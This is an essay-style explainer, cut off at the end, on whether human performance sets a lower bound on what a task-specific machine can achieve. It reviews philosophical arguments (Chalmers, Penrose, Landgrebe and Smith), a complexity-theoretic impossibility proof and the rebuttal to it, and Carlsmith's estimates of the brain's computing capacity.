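# Human ability as a lower bound on what a purpose-built machine can do

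## What is the inference from human ability to machine ability?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do with their minds, such as following a conversation or finding a way through a crowd. People who forecast how far AI will get, and how soon, often start from the human brain, a physical object that already does these things. They reason that if humans can perform a task, a machine built only for that task, with far more computing capacity than the brain, should be able to perform it at least as well.

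The human floor is the level of performance that people already reach on a task. It is a lower bound on what a machine could reach and sets no upper limit. An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving one example of it, which here is the brain. A purpose-built device is a machine that engineers design or train for one task, with whatever sensors and moving parts the task needs.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a bare version of the inference when the University of Toronto awarded him an honorary degree in June 2025 (Kalvapalle, 2025). He told the audience that the brain is "a biological computer" and asked why a digital computer should not do the same things. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life* describes this as his one-sentence summary of why AI will match human abilities.

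Ten years earlier, in an interview with Beyer (2015) in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever had offered a more careful version that concerned only perception. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, yet a person can recognise an object in about a tenth of a second. That leaves time for roughly ten steps in sequence, however many neurons work side by side at each step. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers, where each layer carries out one step and passes its results to the next. Sutskever concluded that a large network with 10 or 15 layers should be able to handle vision. He and Alex Krizhevsky acted on that belief, and in 2012 their networks recognised images much better than any other system of the time.

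### Some computing terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that leaves nothing to judgement, like the rules for long division. A program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can carry out. Systems that learn involve two algorithms. The first is a training algorithm, written by engineers, which adjusts the numbers inside a network until the network's answers fit the examples. The second is the network with its final numbers, which no engineer wrote. Algorithm search means finding a program or a learning method that does the task, whether by evolution, engineers or an automated process.

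Computers carry out this work as arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measures the amount of computing, and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) measures its speed.

Suppose a network needs ten billion operations (10^10 FLOP) to name the face in one photograph. If a camera sends it ten photographs a second, the network needs 10^11 FLOP/s. This is its running compute, the computation a finished system uses while it performs the task. To train the network, engineers might have shown it a million photographs ten times each, using about three times as much computation per photograph because the training algorithm must also work out how to adjust the network's numbers. The total, 3 × 10^17 FLOP, is the training compute, which is used only once, however many faces the network later names.

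Forecasters apply the same measures to the brain, and a common figure is 10^15 FLOP/s. Brains do no arithmetic on decimal numbers, so, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, any such figure is a translation of brain activity into computer operations.

### The six assumptions

Written out in full, the inference looks like this:

1. When people succeed at the task, a physical process produces the success, and a computer can reproduce what that process achieves.
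2. The machine has more capacity than the brain on the measure that matters for the task.
3. Someone can find a suitable program.
4. The machine can get the experience, or the built-in knowledge, that the task needs.
5. Restricting a device to the task does not make the task harder.
6. "At least as well" has a meaning that does not favour people by definition.

Conclusion: a purpose-built device can perform the task at least as well as people do.

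Someone can doubt this argument and still believe that everything is physical. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), for example, are strict materialists, but they argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) is impossible. They describe their opponents' reasoning in three steps: the brain is a physical system, physical laws govern how it changes, and a universal quantum computer could simulate any such system to any desired precision. They reply that the last step is a conjecture about physics, and that even if it is true, a simulation would need the equations and starting state of some 10^26 interacting particles, and nobody can obtain those.

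This is mainly an objection to the assumption that someone can find a program. It is much weaker when applied to a single task than to a whole mind. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can run partial models, such as language models that mostly get syntax right. A device can also recognise faces without simulating anybody's brain.

The assumption about capacity depends heavily on the words "the measure that matters". Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items. A computer does it in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour because people can only sort using slow, general-purpose thought. Very little of the brain's total FLOP/s goes into the sorting. He therefore treats the resources the brain uses as "merely a proof of existence" that a system with those resources can do the task, which leaves open whether a machine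 would need much less or much more. For some tasks, arithmetic may not be the limit, since more FLOP/s would not stop a robot hand from dropping a grape if it cannot feel the grape slipping.

Experience is a separate requirement. A child who learns to tell her aunts apart has seen faces every day of her life, and evolution had already shaped her brain. A machine needs some substitute for both. In the interview with Beyer, Sutskever said that if a model can represent a good solution, the rest is only a matter of getting the data and training it. Those steps can take a lot of work, and in the same conversation he named learning from less data as the huge open problem.

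Restricting the device to one task seems to be an advantage, since it does not also have to digest food or raise children. Sandberg reports that special-purpose hardware can reduce the resources a computation needs by a factor of ten to a hundred. The advantage is less certain for tasks that look narrow but draw on everything a person knows, such as translating a joke.

Whether a machine does a task "at least as well" as a person depends on what counts as doing it. If recognising a face means giving the right name, anyone can score a person and a machine on the same photographs. If it means having the feeling of familiarity that people have, the machine may fail whatever names it gives, and we learn nothing about performance from the inference.

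### Possible, buildable, and built by a date

The word "can" in the conclusion covers three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the laws of nature allow such a device. The next is that we can build one with methods and resources within our reach. The strongest is that we will build one by a given date.

A woman in the early 1980s recognises her neighbour across the street. She accepts that a machine could do the same, since her brain is a physical thing and has just done it. When a friend bets her that shops will sell such a machine by 1990, she bets against it, arguing that nobody knows how to write the program, nobody has collected the photographs, and the computers are too slow. Her views are consistent, because her own success settles, or nearly settles, whether such a machine is possible, but has almost no bearing on how soon one will be sold.

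The history of Sutskever's argument fits her caution, because its claim about what was possible was sound for some thirty years before the 2012 results. He told Beyer that he had seen the argument in a paper from the early 1980s. The facts about slow neurons and quick perception supported it as well then as they did in 2012. By 2012, he and Krizhevsky also had a very fast program for running networks on graphics chips, which let them train larger networks than anyone had before.

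Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a machine could in principle reproduce it. They deny that this makes building such a machine feasible, let alone inevitable in the short run, and they accuse the AI field of making that inference.

They also offer a proof. They suppose that an engineer has perfect data on human behaviour and any learning method she likes, and conclude that her task is still intractable, meaning that the computation it needs grows beyond any feasible amount as situations become more complex. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the flaw. The proof allows the data to follow almost any pattern that a computer could efficiently generate, whereas real human behaviour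 is highly structured. The same reasoning would show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but they have learned to. This reply seems to refute the proof, but it does not remove the distinction between possible and feasible, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable either.

Some well-known versions of the inference combine the claim that machines can match human intelligence with a claim about how soon they will. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes two examples. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that the existence of evolved intelligence should give us great confidence of achieving the same "in short order". The philosopher David Chalmers included the timing in a premise, which says that if evolution can produce human intelligence, then we can probably produce human-level AI "before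 long".

Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps between human ability and machine ability. The argument is that evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it was not hard for evolution, so it is not extremely difficult for engineers, so engineers will probably do it before too long. They point out that the step from evolution to engineers may rest on optimism about engineers, which needs evidence from somewhere other than biology. Sutskever's guess of three, five or maybe ten years, in his Toronto speech, also needs such evidence, because no fact about biological computers yields those numbers.

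### Why forecasters use the inference

If the existence of brains is so little help in predicting when machines will match them, a forecaster might do better to measure what machines can do and extend the curve. This method often works. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for the research organisation RAND, describes one such curve. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a human professional, and finds the length at which AI agents succeed half the time. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months.

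When every machine scores zero on a task, however, there is no upward trend to extrapolate. This is central to the argument of *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Erdil contrasts two ways of forecasting. One extrapolates from past abilities and their rate of change. The other reasons from the difficulty of the task, using the brain's abilities and resource use, the supply of training data, and the resources needed to tell a learner whether it has succeeded. He grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that machines already do with some minimal competence, but he thinks reasoning from the brain is much better for tasks they cannot yet begin. He also expects most of the future economic gains from AI to come from those tasks.

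Erdil's main worked example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Roughly, the calculation assumes that language models could take over about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automation would pay for itself in about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Firms save 30% of the labour cost on these tasks. Labour is about half of their total cost, so the total falls by 15%, and each dollar then buys about 17.6% more output (1/0.85). Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil finds this reasonable for a technology one might describe as better language models. He objects that the estimate keeps the 20% fixed, so over ten years machines take up no task that was beyond them at the start.

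Past forecasts give him some support. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do. It omitted programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation, which by 2025 were among the abilities people cared about most. An influential 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne tied automation to a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, shortly before learned networks made such rules unnecessary for many tasks.

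These cases are not all evidence against the same way of forecasting. Frey and Osborne assumed that future machines would work the way existing ones did, and did not extrapolate a trend. The economist Robin Hanson's forecast is a purer case of extrapolation. In 2012 he asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human ability in the previous twenty years, and projected that the remaining progress would take a century or more.

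Reasoning from the brain has also produced failed forecasts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, trace forecasts of this kind back to I. J. Good. In 1970 he combined an estimate of the brain's size with the trend towards smaller components, and predicted a machine of human ability in 1993, give or take ten years. No such machine existed by the end of 2003. Sarma and colleagues identify the weakness in all such forecasts as the undemonstrated assumption that computing power equal to the brain's brings general intelligence with it. Erdil partly allows for this. He gives four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for matching the brain on a task, and he counts one of them, the discovery of a good enough training algorithm, as still unmet.

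## Does human success prove that a machine could do the task?

In its weakest sense, "can" means only that the laws of nature allow a device that does the task as well as a person. Human success comes close to proving this.

Suppose a task is scored, for example by how many of a thousand photographed faces someone names correctly. Let R stand for everything a machine has to work with, including its speed, memory, sensors and time to answer. A finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them scores as high as any other. Its score is P*(R), the best performance of any program the machine could run, whether or not anybody has written it.

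Suppose a person names 900 of the faces, and a program could carry out the same procedure as the person's brain. Call the resources that this copy needs C. A machine with at least C could run the copy, so the copy is one of the candidates, and the best program must score 900 or more. In general, with H for the human score:

If R is at least C, then P*(R) ≥ H.

A machine with more of every resource can run everything that a smaller machine can, so P*(R) cannot fall as R grows.

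This is the exact form of the human floor. It follows logically if we assume that a program can copy what the brain does, but it leaves out most of what an engineer would want to know.

The inequality does not show which program would do the task. A program a million bits long is one of 2^1,000,000 possible strings, a number with about 300,000 digits. Extra capacity also does not improve a program that an engineer already has. If the program names 600 of the faces, it will finish sooner on a computer a hundred times faster, but it will still name 600.

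The inequality also does not specify the size of C, which may be far larger than the capacity of the brain itself. A modern computer that imitates an old games console usually needs a processor many times faster than the original, because it has to reproduce the behaviour of one chip using instructions meant for another. The problem could be much worse with a brain, because a computer has to calculate the ion movements that happen physically in a neuron. A machine might therefore have a thousand times the brain's capacity and still fall short of C, in which case the inequality does not apply to it. The copy must also be fast enough for the task, since one that ran at a thousandth of the brain's speed could not catch a ball. Programs that need fewer resources than the brain's own often exist, as they do for sorting a list, but the derivation does not guarantee one.

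### Chalmers's emulation and evolutionary arguments

The derivation takes for granted that a program can copy what the brain does. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues for this by way of brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument has three premises:

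1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Conclusion: absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws, and biology suggests that every organ of the body is one. "Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters are whatever stops people from using an ability they have, such as nuclear war, lack of interest or a ban on the research. The premise that emulation would give us AI is close to true by definition, because an emulation behaves roughly as a person does and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

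The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that we will have the capacity. Chalmers derives it from two claims: that a simulation can follow microscopic physical processes as closely as we like, and that we could emulate any machine by simulating it at that level. If both are true, a suitable program exists. But that program might have to simulate every molecule in the brain, which could take more computation than anyone will ever have. To argue that we will actually be able to do it, Chalmers relies on the steady progress of science in understanding and simulating biological machines, which he sees no sign of ending. That progress is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than the argument from physics.

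Chalmers also gives the evolutionary argument that Shulman and Bostrom quote. It reaches the same conclusion as before from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if it did, we can produce AI before long. Evolution worked without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the job much faster. Chalmers notes that one could resist the argument by supposing that evolution had help from a superior intelligence or a nonmechanical process, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complicated to reproduce. He responds by inserting the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, and anyone who suspects a great deal of luck now has to reject the first, by denying that evolution produced intelligence in this unmiraculous way.

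The emulation and evolutionary arguments support different parts of the inference. An emulation would copy human performance on every task at once, so the emulation argument bears directly on whether a machine could match that performance. The evolutionary argument is about the search for algorithms. If it works, it shows that a blind process can find a program as good as the brain's, which the derivation of P*(R) could not show.

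Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the main obstacle and that nobody had come close to the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half. That estimate reflects his reading of the history of AI and doesn't follow from either argument.

Some critics accept that emulation is possible but deny that it would amount to a mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave exactly as we do and still lack understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but sets the matter aside by stipulating that only behaviour counts. This stipulation does not weaken the case for the human floor, since a score on a task already measures behaviour. The relevant objections are those that, if correct, would mean the machine could not achieve the score.

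### Is some human thought beyond any program?

The physicist and mathematician Roger Penrose, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, argues from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, is rich enough for arithmetic, and has consequences that a program can list, then one can construct a true statement of arithmetic that the axioms cannot prove.

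Suppose that some program, F, proves exactly the statements that human mathematicians could ever come to know. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so if they learned that F was equivalent to those methods, they would trust it to prove only truths. They could then follow Gödel's recipe to find a statement that they know is true but F cannot prove, which contradicts the supposition. Penrose concludes that mathematical insight does not come from running a program.

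The usual reply is that the argument requires the mathematicians to know that F proves only truths, and they may be unable to know this. A program equal to all of them might be too complicated for anyone to check, or it might make mistakes, as they do, and in either case there is no contradiction.

Chalmers has a further reply, which works even if Penrose is right. Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system, but one that uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, by Guerzhoy (2026), similarly describes his view as the claim that thought may be a kind of computation, but not one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a digital computer, can perform. If so, engineers could try to build devices that use the same quantum processes. Human ability would then be a lower bound on what those devices can do,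 though not on what digital computers can do.

This objection does not apply to digital computers for most practical tasks. There are only finitely many photographs of a given size, so a table could list every one of them with the best answer beside it. Such a table is a program, so the right answers are computable, even though the table would not fit in the observable universe. The same holds for any task whose questions and answers have a maximum length. A defender of Penrose would have to claim that a digital computer needs vastly more resources than the brain for such a task. That could be true, but Gödel's theorem is no reason to believe it.

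The remaining view is that something nonphysical affects how the brain behaves. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this stronger form and little reason to think that an emulation could not reproduce the effects of consciousness on behaviour, though he does not consider the question entirely settled.

### Is the brain too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith, the materialists who argue that AGI is impossible, set out their case in the 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument in eight steps:

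1. AI is the application of mathematics to modelling the functions of the human brain.
2. The human brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.
5. So nobody can engineer a machine with intelligence equal to or greater than ours.
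6. So AGI is impossible.
7. So an AGI more powerful than people is impossible.
8. So the "Singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence, is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, averaging a complex system's behaviour over time or space loses information about it, and what the system does next depends on more than the last step or two. Conversation is an example, since a person's next remark may depend on something a friend said an hour ago and on an intention formed a second ago. A machine that learns from statistics needs examples that resemble the cases it will meet later, and Landgrebe and Smith think that no adequate stock of examples could exist for conversation. They also argue that an approximate model would not suffice, because its errors grow exponentially in a complex system and it soon has little to do with reality.

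Much of Rapaport's reply concerns the word "impossible", which could mean that no known mathematical method can model complex systems or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger claim, and compare it with Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Turing proved his result, but Rapaport finds no such proof in their book. They survey existing methods and then cite physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, to support the view that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come. Someone living before Newton and Leibniz could have been just as pessimistic about the mathematics of motion.

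Rapaport also rejects Landgrebe and Smith's premise that emulation is the only way. He compares their reasoning to the claim that we can only reach the moon by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. He distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating one, which means giving the same outputs for the same inputs by any steps. Simulation is enough for most AI researchers, and it doesn't have to be perfect, because people also get by on partial models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that no human driver is that reliable, and that the cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total.

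His reply succeeds, I think most readers will agree, against the claim that matters for the human floor.

The exponential growth of errors is a serious obstacle to predicting what one particular brain will do next, but doing a task well does not require that prediction. Identical twins, for example, start out almost alike and soon have quite different thoughts, yet both recognise their mother. Landgrebe and Smith are harder to answer on whether we can build such a machine, because someone still has to find a partial model good enough for the task.

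### Is the program too hard to find by learning?

Van Rooij, Guest and their co-authors concede more than Landgrebe and Smith do. They grant that thought is computation, so they accept that a program with human-like behaviour exists. Their "Ingenia theorem" concerns how hard it is to find such a program, particularly by learning from examples, and does not contradict P*(R) ≥ H.

The theorem is named after Dr Ingenia, the imaginary engineer with perfect data. Each of her examples pairs a situation, written as a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. She must find a program of at most K bits that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

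The standard is deliberately low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Her program has to beat 1% by some margin. The margin may shrink as the situation's length n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With d = 2 and n = 100, a success rate of 1.01% would be enough. Her learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1/n^d.

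To show that even this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces pairs, each consisting of a string x of n bits and a single bit y. We have a guarantee that one of the following is true:

- An efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- No program of at most k bits predicts y with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

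The problem is to tell which case holds. The extra term is tiny (less than 10^-30 when δ = 1/2 and n = 10,000), so this amounts to telling perfect prediction from coin-tossing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

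The proof then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k. With two possible behaviours, chance is 1/2.
3. Run the learning method many times, test each resulting program on fresh pairs, and keep the best.
4. If a perfect program exists, at least one run will almost certainly produce a program that clearly beats 1/2. If no program can beat 1/2 by more than the tiny term, no run will.
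5. The score of the best program therefore settles Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system engineers produce in the near future will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They exempt tasks with a fixed set of possibilities, such as chess, but apply the theorem to language, reasoning and perception individually, so it would affect many purpose-built devices. They add that engineers cannot get round the theorem by modelling the mind piece by piece, because joining the pieces would then give a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. But this argument shows only that either modelling the pieces or joining them must be hard, and a device built for one task does not need to join them.

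Guerzhoy traces the flaw in the proof to a switch between two sources of examples. The method in step 1 learns from human behaviour, but step 2 applies it to examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, and it may fail on those. Such a source could generate its answers with a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to leave no usable pattern. A method that is excellent at learning how people talk could be useless on such examples, so its failure in step 4 would not show whether a perfect program exists.

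Assuming that the method learns from every efficiently sampled source closes the gap, and Guerzhoy notes that the paper's appendix words the assumption this way. The proof then works, but it shows only that no fast method learns everything learnable in principle. Computer scientists have known roughly that since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984, and no engineer needs a method that general.

The proof does not depend on the examples being human behaviour, so it would also rule out learning ImageNet. Guerzhoy points out that the same argument could also "prove" that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

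Van Rooij and colleagues do allow that small cases may be solvable, and a defender might try to put ImageNet among them. Size cannot be the explanation, though. A colour photograph 256 pixels square takes about 1.6 million bits, while a page of 3,000 letters takes about 24,000. Photographs are learnable because they have structure, and convolutional networks, the kind that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012, come with built-in leanings that suit that structure. (The no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learner is best on every problem, do not prevent a learner from suiting this one.)

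Could the proof be repaired?

If people could follow any algorithm, human behaviour could include examples as patternless as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, because human working memory is small and people reach for pen and paper. Learning becomes easier if the examples include what people write down along the way. Without those notes, the problem becomes artificial, like predicting a coded message without seeing the key.

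Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only sources a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too loose to distinguish human behaviour, because it allows sources full of strings no person would produce. Van Rooij and Guest still rely on the theorem in later work.

The 2024 paper also responds to the evidence of working systems by arguing that AI looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. This may be a fair reply to the claim that a system thinks as people do, but it does not defend the theorem, whose standard is a success rate barely above chance. Chatbots beat chance by an enormous margin, because almost every string of a hundred letters is gibberish and they routinely produce replies that a person might have written.

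We might still be unable to find the right built-in leanings for a general human-like system. Guerzhoy argues that nobody has proved that we can't, and that a proof would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

### If minds are intractable, how did Earth produce them?

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy uses the existence of people to argue against claims of this kind. His argument depends on an unsolved question in mathematics, whether P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, and arguments that human-level language is intractable or unlearnable rely on that belief.

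Someone who thinks that everything is physical, and that no physical process can tractably produce a system with human-level language, has to explain how Earth, a physical system, produced us. Guerzhoy concludes that this person must accept either that P = NP, so the problem was never intractable, or that our appearance was an exponentially unlikely event. The second option is logically consistent, particularly as only a planet where the event happened would have anyone to notice it, a selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom examine. But Guerzhoy thinks it much more sensible to doubt that P and NP differ, an unpopular opinion that some experts hold.

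The dilemma is effective against anyone who says that no physical process could produce minds in a feasible time, but it does not answer every sceptic. Intractability describes how the computation needed to solve a whole family of problems grows with their size, and evolution on Earth solved one problem of one size. A family can be intractable while some of its members are easy, as Guerzhoy himself observes in his reply to van Rooij and colleagues, so a sceptic can still believe that P and NP differ and say that ours was an easy case. The dilemma also does not answer a sceptic who objects only to learning from records of human behaviour, since evolution had no such records.

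Evolution could also have had a good chance of producing minds and still have needed far more resources than any engineer could supply. It searched across the surface of a planet for several billion years.

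## How can a machine's computing capacity be compared with the brain's?

The human floor applies to a machine only if the machine has at least C, the resources needed to run a copy of the brain's procedure. Nobody can measure C directly from a brain, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does. Their estimates differ by many powers of ten.

Much recent work takes its figure from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to planning a brick bridge by studying the only existing bridge across the river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design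 might need far fewer.

He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary below 10%. These are personal judgements. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, found no consensus among neuroscientists, and warns that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low numbers. He used four methods, and his shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), gives these results:

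| Method | Starting point | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Model the brain's mechanisms | Synapses and neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up from a part of the brain | Retina, Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| | Retina, neural networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| | Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Apply physical limits on energy | The brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10^21 |
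| Compare communication | Signals between neurons | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

### Counting synapses

Carlsmith gives most weight to modelling the brain's own mechanisms. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre that branches to thousands of other neurons and connects to them at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent that push by adding one number to a running total, which takes one FLOP.

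A common version of the calculation assumes 10^14 synapses, each receiving between 1 and 100 spikes a second:

10^14 synapses × 1 to 100 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s

A billion seconds is about 32 years, so by that age a brain has performed the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. The middle of this range, 10^24 FLOP, is a convenient estimate of lifetime compute, the brain's computation from birth to adulthood. Counting only to age 18 would give 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is not meaningfully different at this level of precision.

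A hundred spikes a second is almost certainly too high an average, because spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. If its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Carlsmith therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1. He also allows for as many as 10^15 synapses, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. He assigns up to 100 FLOP to each, in case a single addition is too simple a model, which makes his upper estimate 10^17 FLOP per second.

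A model also has to compute when each neuron fires. A very simple rule takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, while a detailed simulation of the cell's electrical behaviour takes about a million. With 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning changes the synapses over time, but several of the learning rules neuroscientists propose would increase the compute needed by only a small factor. The brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells, are mostly slower or less precise than spikes, and Carlsmith expects them to add little.

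The agreement between these ranges is not independent confirmation. Carlsmith says that he began with one FLOP per spike, added a margin of a factor of 100, and noticed that this margin would cover a variety of other models.

### How much happens inside a neuron?

The simple count treats a neuron as a device for adding up its inputs. Most of those inputs arrive on branching fibres called dendrites, which may do a good deal of processing before signals reach the cell body. Carlsmith discusses 2020 work by Beniaguev and colleagues in which an artificial neural network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s to imitate one neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^21 FLOP/s. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations a second for the brain, but notes that counting the dendrites, and then the brain's slower chemical processes, would raise the estimate by orders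 of magnitude.

Some high estimates of the brain's computing capacity assume very high firing rates. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain between 8.6 × 10^16 and 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. One of its two calculations assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, the fastest rate that the cell's recovery time allows. On Carlsmith's figures, neurons fire at least a thousand times less often.

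There are also good reasons to think that counting parts gives too high a number. If researchers who did not understand computers applied the same method to Nvidia's V100, a chip widely used for AI when Carlsmith wrote, they would find 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would conclude that the chip performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so their estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith argues that someone who does not know how a system works may model it at the wrong level. Synapses might be more like transistors than arithmetic units. There is some experimental support for this, since about ten variables can often summarise the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons.

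A model that needs less computation can also do the same job as a detailed one. Sandberg compares two ways to simulate a neuron for one millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP. A model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may reproduce the firing behaviour well enough.

Nobody can yet build a brain to test which details it needs. Biologists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. The experts he interviewed tended to rely on a default assumption. Some trusted simple models until evidence showed that more detail was necessary, while others assumed that the detail mattered until proven otherwise.

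The very high figures matter less for a purpose-built device, which may be able to do its task without copying every neuron.

### Scaling up from the eye

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing capacity without addressing the question of what neurons do. He started with a part of the brain's work that computers could already perform, that of the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He took its function to be detecting edges and motion, and judged that a computer would need about 10^9 calculations a second for that. He scaled this up by a factor of about 10^5 to get 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

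Carlsmith puts the factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain between 10^3 and 10^6, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Multiplying Moravec's 10^9 for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. The retina also does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20. Estimates of the brain's capacity based on the retina therefore differ by a factor of up to a hundred million.

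Moravec used what a machine achieved to draw a conclusion about the brain, which reverses the inference behind the human floor. He had to assume that the rest of the brain would take as little computation to replace, for its size, as the retina. If a programmer found a way to detect edges with a tenth of the computation, Moravec's estimate for the brain would fall tenfold, although nothing about brains would have changed. Anyone who uses his figure to argue that a computer with 10^14 calculations a second could match a person is therefore assuming much of the conclusion.

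Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the region that handles signals from the eyes. His example of a machine that does part of its job is EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories and uses about 10^9 FLOP for each. People can recognise about ten images a second, so the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. The middle version of the estimate then goes as follows:

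1. Suppose that fully human recognition would take 100 times as much, since networks of this kind make mistakes that people do not. That makes 10^12 FLOP/s.
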